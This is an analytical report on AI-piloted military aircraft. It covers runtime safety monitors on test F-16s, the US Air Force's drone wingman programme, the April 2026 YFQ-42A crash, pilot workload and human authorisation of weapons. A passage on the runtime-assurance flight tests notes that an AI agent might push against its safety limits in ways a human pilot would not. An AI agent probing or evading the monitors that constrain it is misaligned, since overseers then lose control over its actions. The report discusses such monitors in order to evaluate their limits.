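A safety pilot can't catch every mistake. Two jets flying at each other, each at 550 miles an hour, close nearly a kilometre in two seconds, which leaves little time to recognize an error and reach for a switch. Engineers also can't check an agent's response to every possible state in advance.

Runtime assurance avoids both problems by placing a simple program between the agent and the aircraft. A monitor reads the aircraft's state, a switching rule determines when danger is too close, and a backup manoeuvre takes the aircraft to safety. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) explains that proving an unfamiliar autopilot safe can cost too much, whereas engineers can afford to verify a much simpler recovery controller. Developers can then change the agent every week without changing the safety layer.

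The ground collision system on today's F-16s works this way, except that it guards against a human's mistakes. Suppose an agent flies at 200 metres a second in a 30 degree dive, and the backup manoeuvre is a pull-up at about 5 g along a circle with a radius of 1,000 metres. The jet loses 134 metres during the pull-up (1,000 × (1 − cos 30°)), rounded up here to 140. It also descends 100 metres (200 × sin 30°) for every second before the pull-up begins, while the monitor detects the danger and the wings roll level. With one second of delay, the monitor must therefore act before the jet drops below about 240 metres, plus a margin for trees and errors in the terrain map.

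A fixed minimum height would not work as a switching rule, because the height needed changes sharply with speed and dive angle. All figures in the table are based on the same turning force and a one-second delay, and are rounded up to the next 10 metres.

| Speed | Dive angle | Lost in pull-up | Lost in delay | Must act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 30° | 140 m | 100 m | 240 m |
| 300 m/s | 30° | 310 m | 150 m | 460 m |
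| 200 m/s | 60° | 500 m | 180 m | 680 m |

The monitor has to keep predicting the path the jet would take if the backup manoeuvre began now, and switch to it before the lowest point of that path reaches the ground. With an extra safety margin of several hundred metres, the system would keep interrupting a jet that was flying low on purpose. Lazarus and colleagues note that recovery manoeuvres are likely to disrupt the mission. In combat, an unnecessary pull-up could expose the aircraft to the missile it was hiding from.

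Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024. Instead of switching abruptly, their software blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin along the predicted backup path, and β sets how sharply the backup's share of the command rises as that margin shrinks. If β is 0.01 per metre (an illustrative value), the backup has a 5 percent share of the command at a margin of 300 metres, 37 percent at 100 metres and full control at zero. The backup manoeuvre in the tests was a level 180-degree turn, which keeps the jet away from a forbidden area as well as from the ground.

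The team flew 14 test points in five flights, with limits on g-forces, altitude and location. A human pilot, not an AI agent, tried to break the limits. The altitude floor was 18,700 feet, so the jet would still have had miles of air below it if the software had failed. The software kept the jet above the floor and out of the forbidden area every time, even when the pilot pushed hard against it.

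Singletary and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate, although the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g in some tests. They had limited the commanded g-force and assumed the jet would follow it closely, but the real controls overshot. They suggest setting the limit slightly lower to allow for the overshoot. Near the altitude floor, the jet also bobbed as control shifted between pilot and software, and the system intervened earlier than necessary.

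The mathematical guarantee of safety applies to a simplified aircraft, treated as a single point flying without wind. The flights are good evidence that the method also works on a real aircraft, at least in the conditions tested. But the system's designers evaluated it themselves, working with the Test Pilot School, and Singletary runs a company that turns this research into products. An AI agent might also push against the limits in ways a human pilot wouldn't think of, as the outside turn in Have Remy suggests.

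The Air Force has since tested safety limits on an outside supplier's agent in the HAVE HOLIDAYS project, which ran alongside HAVE HEAT. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Air Force's own account by Kohler, reports that testers evaluated rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. It doesn't report how often the agent reached a limit or whether the rules always worked.

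### What a monitor cannot judge

A monitor can guard against a crash because instruments measure height, a formula gives the height needed and a pull-up is nearly always the right response. Judging whether a target is hostile has none of these advantages. An infrared sensor detects a hot engine, which may belong to an enemy bomber, an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken radio. Crews tell them apart using identification signals, flight plans, intelligence and the rules for opening fire, any of which may be wrong or out of date. There is no safe fallback either, because holding fire can get a friendly crew killed.

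Engineers can still write useful limits on weapons, such as a monitor that blocks any missile launch outside a marked area. But the monitor would allow a shot at an airliner that had strayed inside, and it would depend on whoever drew the area having good information.

In the F-16 tests, the pilot in the cockpit makes up for some of this, because a person can recognise an airliner and switch the agent off. DARPA plans to pass its agents on to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, whose jets have no cockpit. The person supervising the agent will be in another aircraft or on the ground, possibly watching several drones over a radio link that an enemy can jam.

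## The US Air Force's drone wingman programme

On 17 June 2026 the US Air Force awarded its first production contracts for drone wingmen, under the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, will build the FQ-42A Vengeance. Anduril, a defence company that also writes autonomy software, will build the FQ-44A Fury. The prototypes' names begin with an extra Y, as in YFQ-42A. Both aircraft are meant to carry missiles or sensors and reduce the risk to the pilots they fly with.

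### What the Air Force bought

The contracts cover the first three production lots, and the two companies are together due to deliver at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The price is classified, but Timothy Helfrich, the officer in charge of buying fighters, said it is at or below the goal of about $30 million per aircraft, a third of the cost of an F-35.

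By October the service was aiming for 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and about 1,000 in all, according to ExecutiveGov. If it has only the promised 150 at the end of 2030, it will need another 350 within two years, so production has to speed up sharply at some point.

Despite the contracts, the funding is not yet settled. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* reports that the award for the first lot has to wait for the 2027 budget, in which the Air Force requested $996.5 million to start buying. At $30 million each, that would pay for at most about 33 aircraft, if none of it went on spares or equipment. In late November, General Atomics was still building aircraft with its own money, according to its press release *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026).

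The Air Force is buying the mission autonomy software separately. Six companies hold six-year contracts that let them compete for orders: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. In June the service gave Anduril, Collins and Shield AI six months to get as close as they could to the standard it requires for initial operational use. It will then keep one or two of them for another six months and pick a primary supplier by summer 2027. It also plans a large fly-off at the three-year point and may then switch to another company in the pool.

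The first cut is therefore due around mid-December 2026. Helfrich said on 28 September that the service was "getting close" to it, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones in the coming* (2026). The Air Force had announced no result by early December.

The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a supplier "provides a combat capability aligned with warfighter needs and feedback", according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). This gives suppliers a reason to listen to pilots. But the phrase needs a measurable definition, or the Air Force and its suppliers will argue over whether the full fee is due for software that flies well but misreads one order in fifty.

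Anduril builds one of the two aircraft and is also competing to supply the software for both. If it loses the software competition, its own jet will fly on a rival's software, and Anduril will have little commercial reason to make that software work well. The Air Force protects against this with a government-owned interface.

### From a pilot's order to the aircraft

Suppose a fighter pilot orders a drone to patrol a box of airspace. A radio link carries the order to the drone's mission autonomy software, which plans a route and issues commands such as a heading, height and speed. The flight control software then works out how far to move the control surfaces and the throttle. As the aircraft moves, its instruments measure its position and speed, and both programs use these readings to correct their next commands.

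The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA, is a common standard for connecting mission software to an aircraft. In principle, a program that follows it can send the same command to either jet, and the manufacturer's flight control software translates it into movements that suit the airframe. Without the standard, each new program would need a custom connection to each aircraft, and perhaps only the manufacturer would know enough to build one. The Air Force owns the standard but pays licence fees for companies' mission software, although some news reports call that software government-owned.

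The first flights with outside mission software took place in February 2026. FlightGlobal's *US Air Force confirms selection of first autonomous fighter coming by year-end* (2026) dates the first flight of Collins's Sidekick on General Atomics's YFQ-42A to 12 February and that of Shield AI's Hivemind on Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury to 24 February. According to Air Force Times, General Atomics said an operator on the ground sent commands to its jet for more than four hours and the jet followed them accurately. When the Air Force announced that it had integrated software into both prototypes, Hivemind had not yet flown on the Fury, and Anduril was still looking forward to flying it "very soon".

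Helfrich said the work "proves that we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". In the flights, two software companies each ran a program on a jet that another company had built. Each company's software flew on only one of the two jets, so the flights don't show that a program can move from one to the other. Collins and Shield AI both told FlightGlobal that their software works with either aircraft.

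Anduril says its Lattice software found the target when a Fury fired a missile in July, and Shield AI says its Hivemind software was carrying out the orders when an F-22 pilot directed a Fury in October. If both companies are right, the same type of aircraft can run mission software from competing companies.

### What needs retesting after a swap

A shared standard lets an aircraft interpret the software's commands, but its response may differ from what the software was built for. For example, a jet may be flying towards the edge of its patrol area at 250 metres a second. The radius of a level turn is v² / (g × tan φ), where v is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At a 60 degree bank the radius is about 3.7 kilometres, so the software should start a right-angle turn 3.7 kilometres before the boundary. If the aircraft can bank only 45 degrees with its current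 load, the radius is 6.4 kilometres. Starting the turn at 3.7 kilometres would then take the jet 2.7 kilometres outside its area, perhaps into another aircraft's path.

These bank limits are invented. Engineers can avoid the problem by having the software look up the limits of whichever jet it is flying, but they must then be sure the stored limits are correct for every load of fuel and missiles. General Atomics traced the April crash of a YFQ-42A to an autopilot error about the jet's weight and centre of gravity.

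Weapons raise a similar problem. The Vengeance can carry missiles in an internal bay, whereas the Fury carries them only under its wings (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons*). Missiles in a bay don't add to the jet's radar signature, so a Vengeance may be able to get closer to an enemy before it fires. Software trained on the Fury might fail to use that advantage, while software trained on the Vengeance might take a Fury too close.

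How much testers need to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Earlier results that still count | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New mission software, same aircraft | Handling, flight control, physical release of missiles | Tactics, response to orders, behaviour without a link, all software steps before a weapon release |
| Same mission software, different aircraft | Interpretation of orders, some simulated tactics | Manoeuvres near the aircraft's limits, use of its sensors, timing of weapon release |
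| Small update, same aircraft | Most results, if engineers can show that the change is isolated | Past failures, a standard set of simulated missions, a few flights |

Engineers will struggle to show that a change is isolated if the software uses machine learning. Retraining a model to fix how it flies turns can alter many of its parameters, including some that affect how it behaves in combat. Runtime assurance helps, but engineers must still set the monitor's limits for each type of aircraft.

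Shield AI hopes the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. A computer can run thousands of simulated missions in a night, so some retesting is possible before the next flight. But those missions will catch only the faults the simulator can reproduce, and the earlier F-16 flights revealed differences between simulation and the real jet.

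### The tests from July to December

After the February flights, the Air Force moved on to missiles, exercises and control from a crewed fighter.

| When (2026) | What happened in the air | What was simulated or undisclosed | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | A YFQ-44A released an AIM-120 air-to-air missile | Digital target, inert missile | Air Force, Anduril |
| July | A military unit flew sorties from Creech Air Force Base | Simulated scenarios | Air Force |
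| October | An F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A | Simulated combat tasks | Air Force; Shield AI named the software |
| 26 October | Several drones flew in formation | Number and type of aircraft undisclosed | Shield AI |
| November | A YFQ-42A released an AIM-120 from its internal bay | Digital target | Air Force, General Atomics |
| December | Four drones flew to Florida for Exercise Emerald Flag | No results yet | Air Force, flight trackers |

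The Air Force calls the July and November firings "live-fire" tests. In July, an aircraft fired a physical missile at a digital target, and an Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The November test also used a physical missile and a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*).

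Testers prepared carefully for each firing, first flying the aircraft with inert missiles attached to check its handling, then checking the data link between aircraft and weapon. The firings are good evidence that the jets can release a missile safely on command, but they provide little evidence about whether a drone's sensors can find a real aircraft that is trying to hide, or whether the missile would hit it. An Australian MQ-28 drone had already destroyed a real flying target with an AIM-120 in December 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026).

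The Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how the Air Force should use the aircraft, operated them in the exercise at Creech, in Nevada. The unit practised Agile Combat Employment, in which small teams operate from scattered bases so that an enemy can't destroy a whole force in one attack. MeriTalk reports that it flew sorties over several days, some alongside crewed aircraft.

Such an exercise can reveal problems that would stay hidden at a test centre full of company engineers, such as a refuelling step that takes too long or a fault that only the manufacturer can diagnose. The Air Force's account mentions no problems and does not compare the number of sorties planned with the number flown. Wilsbach, the service's chief of staff, said the lessons would "directly influence" how it uses the aircraft, but did not name any of them.

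In the October test, an F-22 pilot sent broad instructions to a single Fury, whose software determined how to carry them out. The drone performed what the Air Force called dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) lists six organisations that took part, including a squadron that tests equipment for operational use.

The flight showed that a fighter pilot can send an order from the cockpit to another company's aircraft and get the intended kind of manoeuvre. This was an advance on February, when General Atomics' operator was on the ground. But the Air Force didn't say what else the F-22 pilot had to do at the time, which matters because directing a drone on a quiet test range is much easier than directing it while searching for enemy fighters.

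The only evidence for the formation flight is Shield AI's own account. The company said in November that Hivemind had flown several CCAs together and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, as Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports. It did not disclose the number or type of aircraft. The number matters because any pair of drones can collide or chase the same target, and four drones form six pairs, while two form only one. Shield AI also had a strong incentive to publicise a success, because the Air Force's first software cut was weeks away.

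Emerald Flag should be a harder test. According to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026), two drones of each type flew from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida at the start of December. CCAs have never before joined an exercise with a large mixed force. Emerald Flag usually focuses on airborne networks and the systems commanders use to direct aircraft (UA.News, *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*). Many aircraft will share those networks, so delays and conflicting orders are more likely to show up than they were with one F-22 and one drone.

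### How many drones can one pilot direct?

The fullest public account of supervising a CCA comes from Major Greg Search, a test pilot and the first Air Force pilot to operate one. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) gives his personal views and describes the first live flight of the programme's shared autonomy software. The software had to hold a height and speed and choose which way to turn to stay inside a marked area, which an ordinary autopilot could have done. When the aircraft made a turn that Search thought inappropriate, he ordered it onto a heading agreed before the flight, to reduce the risk of a collision.

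Search argues that pilots will have to unlearn part of that instinct. In older aircraft, unexpected behaviour usually means a fault, but an AI agent may do something unexpected because it has found a better solution, such as cutting a corner of its patrol route to cover more ground. If pilots override every unexpected action, he says, the Air Force will have paid billions for just another drone. Search has reviewed the three volumes of flying manuals that Air Combat Command has drafted for these aircraft, and he says no guidance yet teaches operators how to tell whether unexpected behaviour is a better solution or a fault.

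Search is right that a surprise isn't proof of a fault, but his proposal still leaves the operator with a very hard judgement. Search had an expert on call and no enemy to fight, and he chose to override. A pilot under attack has less time and less help, and may accept whatever the drone does, which is automation bias. Search suggests using simulators to estimate how reliably an agent performs each task, then giving operators those probabilities in advance. That would help if the simulated conditions resemble combat, and he warns that operators must judge how closely they do.

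Search is often asked how many drones a person can fly at once. His answer is one if the person is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if they are patrolling fixed areas. A simple formula shows why the range is so wide. If a supervisor can spare a fraction f of their time, each drone needs a decision every T seconds, and each decision takes s seconds, the most drones they can handle is:

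N = f × T / s

The figures below are assumptions, with 15 seconds for each decision.

| Situation | Time to spare | Each drone needs a decision every | Most drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on the ground, quiet patrols | 50% | 60 minutes | 120 |
| Fighter pilot on the way to a fight | 10% | 5 minutes | 2 |
| Fighter pilot in a fight | 10% | 30 seconds | 0.2 |

In the last row, the pilot can't keep up with even one drone. Search gives a similar example, in which a pilot chasing an enemy fighter at full speed can send an instruction only once every five minutes. The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the drones need decisions one at a time. In a real fight, several are likely to need one at once.

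The Air Force can increase the number of drones per pilot by letting the software make more decisions, which lengthens T. It can also pass control to someone with more time, such as an operator on a tanker or on the ground, though that person may have a worse view of the fight and a longer radio link. The October flight used one pilot and one drone, and the Air Force released no measure of the pilot's workload, so the test provides no public evidence of how many drones a pilot can manage.

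### Who authorises a weapon?

In its July press release, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), the Air Force says that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. In Anduril's account of the July firing, which is consistent with this rule, its software found the target, an operator ordered the attack and the aircraft fired. Search also expects that the agent could one day control a whole flight except for choosing targets and using weapons.

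In the same press release, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, says the aircraft can run the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This could mean that a pilot picks one enemy aircraft and the software handles the mechanics of the launch, which would plainly keep the pilot in the loop. It could also mean that the pilot marks out an area and a period of time, and the software fires at whatever fits the target description. A person would set the conditions in both cases but would judge the target only in the first. The Air Force's rule seems to require that narrower reading, and the service could easily confirm it.

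Jamming makes the question harder. The release says the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", which can't be literally true once an enemy has cut the link. Older uncrewed aircraft follow a fixed routine when they lose contact, so operators know in advance what the aircraft will do. Search points out that agents may not follow such a routine.

A link could fail after a pilot approves a shot but before the drone fires. If the drone fires anyway, the pilot can't call off the attack on learning that the target is friendly. If it holds fire, an enemy with a good jammer can stop the whole fleet from firing. The Air Force could put a time limit on each approval, but even in 30 seconds, two jets flying towards each other at 300 metres a second each close 18 kilometres. The release doesn't specify how long an approval lasts.

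The rules also need to establish who is responsible for mistakes. Search wants the manuals to define an operator's responsibility as conditions change, because otherwise crews will have no reason to trust the aircraft or take responsibility for what they do. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, covers these aircraft, but he thinks it is the wrong place for rules this detailed.

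### Buying before the tests are finished

The Air Force has chosen its aircraft but won't choose their main software until about a year later. Nobody can have completed operational testing of the full system by then, because it doesn't exist yet.

The Air Force still has good reasons to buy early. It needs more than a couple of prototypes to hold large exercises and find out how the aircraft work in groups. According to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, Anduril says its first production aircraft are for testing and validation before they go to ordinary units. Helfrich says the production jets are fundamentally the same as the prototypes, which lowers the risk of surprises in the airframe. Engineers can correct software after delivery, and a drone has no pilot on board to die in a crash, although people on the ground or in nearby aircraft might.

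The Air Force also has a new rapid process for operational testing. At Creech, staff from its Operational Test and Evaluation Center watched an exercise that the Experimental Operations Unit was already running. Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, who commands the centre, said his teams can use such exercises to gather data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process".

This puts independent testers in touch with real users much earlier and costs less than a separate trial. But the unit running the exercise chooses what happens, and because it wants to learn how to use the aircraft, it may not want to spend a day on jammed radios and contradictory orders. If the testers only watch, they will get data only on the conditions the unit chose. They should be able to add hard cases of their own and record which version of the software flew each one.

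Test data is also scarce. The programme has reported two missile firings in 2026, both successful, but a system that failed half the time would succeed twice in a row one time in four. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, testers need about 300 attempts without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05). The Air Force won't fire 300 missiles in testing, so most of the evidence will have to come from simulation, with enough real flights to check that the simulator is accurate.

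That checking costs money, and the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would cut nearly $137 million, about a tenth, from the Air Force's request for the programme's research and development. The White House wants nearly $1 billion to start buying aircraft.

The cost of buying too early depends on what turns out to be wrong. A software fault may need only an update and another round of tests, whereas a badly placed antenna means taking apart every aircraft already delivered. The worst outcome would be finding that a pilot in combat can direct only one drone when the plan assumed two or more, because the Air Force would then have bought more aircraft than its pilots could use. The first lots are a reasonable risk, since the service needs some of those aircraft for testing. Before it commits to 500, it should measure how many drones a pilot can direct in realistic combat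 conditions and have someone outside the programme check the result.

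## The crash of a YFQ-42A in April 2026

At around 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, one of the Vengeance prototypes, crashed shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. The crash injured nobody but destroyed the aircraft. General Atomics later blamed its own autopilot, a new design that had made only a few dozen flights. The Air Force ordered the Vengeance into production about ten weeks after the crash.

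### From crash to contract

General Atomics announced a pause in flying and declined to speculate about the cause in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day. Its spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". That is a fair description of how they protected people on the ground, but they did not protect the aircraft. The Aviationist (2026) named the site as Gray Butte Airport, near Palmdale.

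General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the crash together. According to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*, flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash. General Atomics announced the resumption a day later in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). It attributed the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" and said that unnamed "technical authorities" had endorsed a software change. The production contract followed on 17 June, four weeks after flights resumed.

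Nearly everything the public knows about the cause therefore comes from the manufacturer, which was competing for that contract at the time. The Air Force took part in the review. Its statement says the programme "identified a risk" and cleared the jet to fly, but adds nothing about how the autopilot went wrong.

The service often publishes more than this after a crash. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) announced a report on a $23.6 million Reaper that crashed in August 2025. The command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* gives pilot error as the cause of a Reaper crash in California in January 2023, when a contractor was flying the aircraft. Both Reapers belonged to the Air Force, and different rules may apply to a prototype in a company's test programme. No comparable report on the YFQ-42A appears to have come out by early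 December 2026. The report on the August 2025 crash took almost a year, so one on the YFQ-42A may still follow.

### The autopilot and the AI pilot

The fault was in the flight control software, and neither General Atomics nor the Air Force has reported a machine learning failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that the autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy software that Collins and Shield AI are developing. General Atomics has not said in its statements whether any mission software was running during the flight.

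Some records nevertheless list the crash as an AI failure. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, classifies the crash as one in its entry *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), which refers to an investigation into "the AI system's malfunction". A language model wrote the entry, apparently before the company had given a cause. Anyone who counts AI accidents from such a database will include this crash unless they check what failed.

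The crash still matters for AI pilots, because an aircraft may crash even when its mission software chooses the right turn, if the autopilot moves the control surfaces by the wrong amount. Runtime assurance may not prevent this, since its backup manoeuvre usually depends on the same flight control software.

### Nonlinear dynamic inversion

*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), published by Aviation Week, reports a June interview in which General Atomics's president, David Alexander, gave more detail. The company's standard autopilot suits long-endurance drones that never manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed what Alexander called "a fighter autopilot", so the company built one using nonlinear dynamic inversion.

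A conventional autopilot measures the difference between the aircraft's desired and actual motion, then moves the controls in proportion. Engineers have to tune those proportions for many combinations of speed and altitude. A dynamic inversion controller uses a mathematical model that predicts how the aircraft will respond to any movement of its control surfaces. The software works backwards through the model from the desired motion to the control movement that should produce it.

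Aviation Today's *Tailored to Trap* (2012) describes the same method in the F-35. The jet's three versions share one set of control laws, but each has its own on-board model, which a Lockheed Martin diagram shows as containing aerodynamic, engine and mass data. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) considers this a main advantage because engineers can move a finished design to a similar aircraft by updating the model. That would suit General Atomics, which wants to build a family of drones around a common core. The method also makes the jet's handling depend on the numbers in the model.

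For pitch, the movement of the nose up or down, the physics reduces to:

I × α = M + k × δ

Here α is the pitch acceleration and I is the aircraft's resistance to being rotated. M is the turning effect (moment) that the air already exerts on the aircraft, δ is the deflection of the control surface, and k is the moment that each unit of deflection adds. To get a desired acceleration α*, the software solves for the deflection:

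δ = (I × α* − M) / k

The pitching moment, M, depends on the centre of gravity, because an aircraft in flight rotates about that point and lift has more leverage the further away it acts. Suppose the wings produce 40 kilonewtons of lift, enough to hold up about four tonnes, and the centre of gravity is 0.1 metres behind its position in the software's model. The software then leaves 40 × 0.1 = 4 kilonewton metres of nose-up moment uncorrected. If the moment of inertia, I, is 20,000 kg m², the nose accelerates upwards at 0.2 radians per second squared, or about 11 degrees per second squared. Without correction, it is nearly 6 degrees too high after one second and 23 degrees after two, which could stall a slow aircraft just after take-off.

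If the software underestimates the aircraft's weight by 10 percent, it may command 10 percent too little lift, which would put the jet more than 4 metres below its intended path after three seconds. All these figures are assumptions, not data about the YFQ-42A.

A real controller also measures how the aircraft is moving and corrects for deviations, so an error of ten centimetres need not cause a crash. But the correction may come too late, or the control surface may already have moved as far as it can. A centre of gravity too far back also makes the aircraft less stable. *Robust control for uncertain air-to-air missile systems* (2024) explains that when a missile's centre of gravity is behind its centre of lift, any disturbance grows instead of dying out. The same mechanics apply to an aircraft.

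An incremental version of the method relies less on the model. According to *Stability and Performance Analysis for SISO Incremental Flight Control* (2020), it measures the aircraft's rotational acceleration and uses it to adjust the controls, though sensor delays can badly degrade it. *Accurate Tracking of Aggressive Quadrotor Trajectories using Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion* (2018) reports that the incremental controller quickly reached the commanded acceleration even when its model was far off, whereas the ordinary version tracked worse as the model's error grew. That work concerned small four-rotor drones, which are very different from a jet fighter. Trimble's article doesn't specify which version General Atomics chose.

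How the miscalculation led to the crash has not been published. Someone may have loaded a wrong figure, or the software may have misjudged where the fuel was or used correct values wrongly. Alexander described layers of limits that stop the autopilot from overstressing the airframe, and said that scaling them with speed "gets really complicated". The scaling matters because aerodynamic force rises with the square of speed, so a given control-surface deflection has about four times the effect at 200 metres a second that it has at 100. He did not say whether these limits played a part in the crash.

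### What 43 flights can show

Alexander defended the new autopilot by noting that it had only "like 43 flights", compared with 9.3 million flight hours over nearly 700,000 sorties for the standard one.

Sorties are a fairer comparison than hours, because the aircraft crashed just after take-off and each sortie includes only one take-off. The standard autopilot's flights average about 13 hours, most of which is presumably spent cruising. Even by sorties, it has made about 16,000 times as many flights as the new one. Alexander did not say how many aircraft the standard autopilot has lost, so his figures show its experience but not its failure rate. Little of that experience applies to the new autopilot, because it works differently and flies a much more agile aircraft.

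One loss in 43 flights is a rate of 2.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.06 percent to 12 percent. If the true rate were at the low end, the chance of any loss in 43 flights would be only about 2.5 percent, and if it were at the high end, the chance of one loss or none would be about the same. The record is therefore compatible with almost any rate in that range and hard to reconcile with rates outside it.

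The interval is too wide to use for fleet planning. If 150 aircraft each flew 50 times a year, the Air Force would lose four or five a year at the low end and most of the fleet within a few months at the high end.

The calculation also assumes that every flight carries the same risk. Test pilots and engineers usually start with gentle flights and work up to harder ones, so earlier successes may be a poor guide to the risk of later flights. Alexander gave his count after the jet had resumed flying, so the 43 flights may include some with the corrected software.

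A run of flights without a loss is easier to interpret. After n such flights, the highest loss rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3/n. The same calculation gives the figure of about 300 missile firings without a failure to rule out a 1 percent failure rate.

| Flights without a loss | The loss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

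Forty-three flights without a loss would thus have been consistent with a loss rate as high as one in fourteen, so the clean record before the crash was weaker evidence of safety than it probably looked.

### Counting flights after a software change

When the YFQ-42A resumed flying on 20 May, the company had not published any flight record for its corrected autopilot. The earlier safe flights also used the faulty software, so anyone who excludes the crash because engineers have fixed the fault must explain why those flights should still count.

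Flights made before the fix remain good evidence about the engine, wings and landing gear, which the fix presumably left alone. General Atomics has not published what it changed. If engineers only corrected one stored number, the earlier flights are also reasonable evidence about the autopilot. If they rewrote how the software calculates weight and balance, those flights are weaker evidence, because a dynamic inversion controller uses those values throughout the flight.

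The aircraft has since flown alongside F-35s and F-15Es, and one arrived at Creech in September, according to *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base* (Stassis, 2026). The November missile test, also covered in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026), is especially relevant because releasing a missile immediately changes an aircraft's weight and balance. An AIM-120 weighs roughly 150 kilograms. If it hung one metre from the centre of gravity of a four-tonne aircraft, releasing it would shift the centre of gravity by about 4 centimetres. The successful shot is some evidence that the autopilot can handle such a change, but it was a single release under planned conditions.

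Flights alone can't establish a loss rate of 0.1 percent before production, so engineers need other evidence. In simulation they can fly thousands of take-offs with different fuel loads, weights and centres of gravity, including incorrect ones. Three thousand runs without a failure would put an upper bound of about 0.1 percent on the failure rate in simulation, but the real aircraft may differ. A risk particularly relevant to this crash is that the simulator and the autopilot could take their mass data from the same faulty source, in which case their figures would match and the test would pass.

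Mathematical analysis can establish how large an error the controller tolerates before it loses control, across a range of conditions instead of one flight at a time, but its conclusions hold only as far as its equations match the aircraft. Tests with the real flight computer connected to a simulated aircraft can reveal delays and faulty connections that a purely digital simulation leaves out. Technicians can also check for a wrong stored value directly by putting the aircraft on scales with different amounts of fuel and comparing the measured centre of gravity with the software's figure.

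NASA used several of these steps for a dynamic inversion controller on an F/A-18. Miller's *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* describes hardware-in-the-loop tests followed by flight tests. The flight results agreed well with the simulation, and the jet generally handled well, though with "some noteworthy deficiencies". General Atomics says its fix passed a "stringent evaluation" but doesn't list the tests.

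### Test risk and operational risk

Helfrich, the Air Force's head of fighter buying, told reporters that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. He has a good case, because finding a fault through a crash in the desert with nobody on board is much less harmful than finding it through a crash beside a crewed fighter in combat. The Air Force also found this fault before it ordered the jet.

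Wolfe (2026), in *GA-ASI Lays Out No Date for Resumption Of YFQ-42A Flights After Mishap*, objects that the "fail fast" method defence officials have borrowed from Silicon Valley needs many quick trials, which one crash can stop when a company has only a few expensive prototypes. Helfrich answered that the programme had two suppliers, and that airmen flew Anduril's jet, the Fury, in an exercise the same week. That kept the wider programme moving, but testers could learn nothing from the Fury's flights about the autopilot of the Vengeance, which did not fly for more than six weeks.

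Whether losing the aircraft was acceptable also depends on whether engineers could have found the fault on the ground. Some faults only appear in flight, and losing a prototype to one of those is acceptable for the sake of faster development. Scales and simulation can often catch a wrong weight or centre of gravity. People outside the review cannot tell which kind of fault this was unless General Atomics publishes how it arose and led to the crash.

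## AI-piloted aircraft in other air forces

In late 2025, a Turkish drone and an Australian drone each destroyed a real jet-powered target with a missile. An American CCA first fired a missile about seven months later, at a digital target. Sweden had let an AI agent fly a fighter in mock combat earlier in 2025. In November 2025, China's air force released footage of a combat drone flying beside its fighters.

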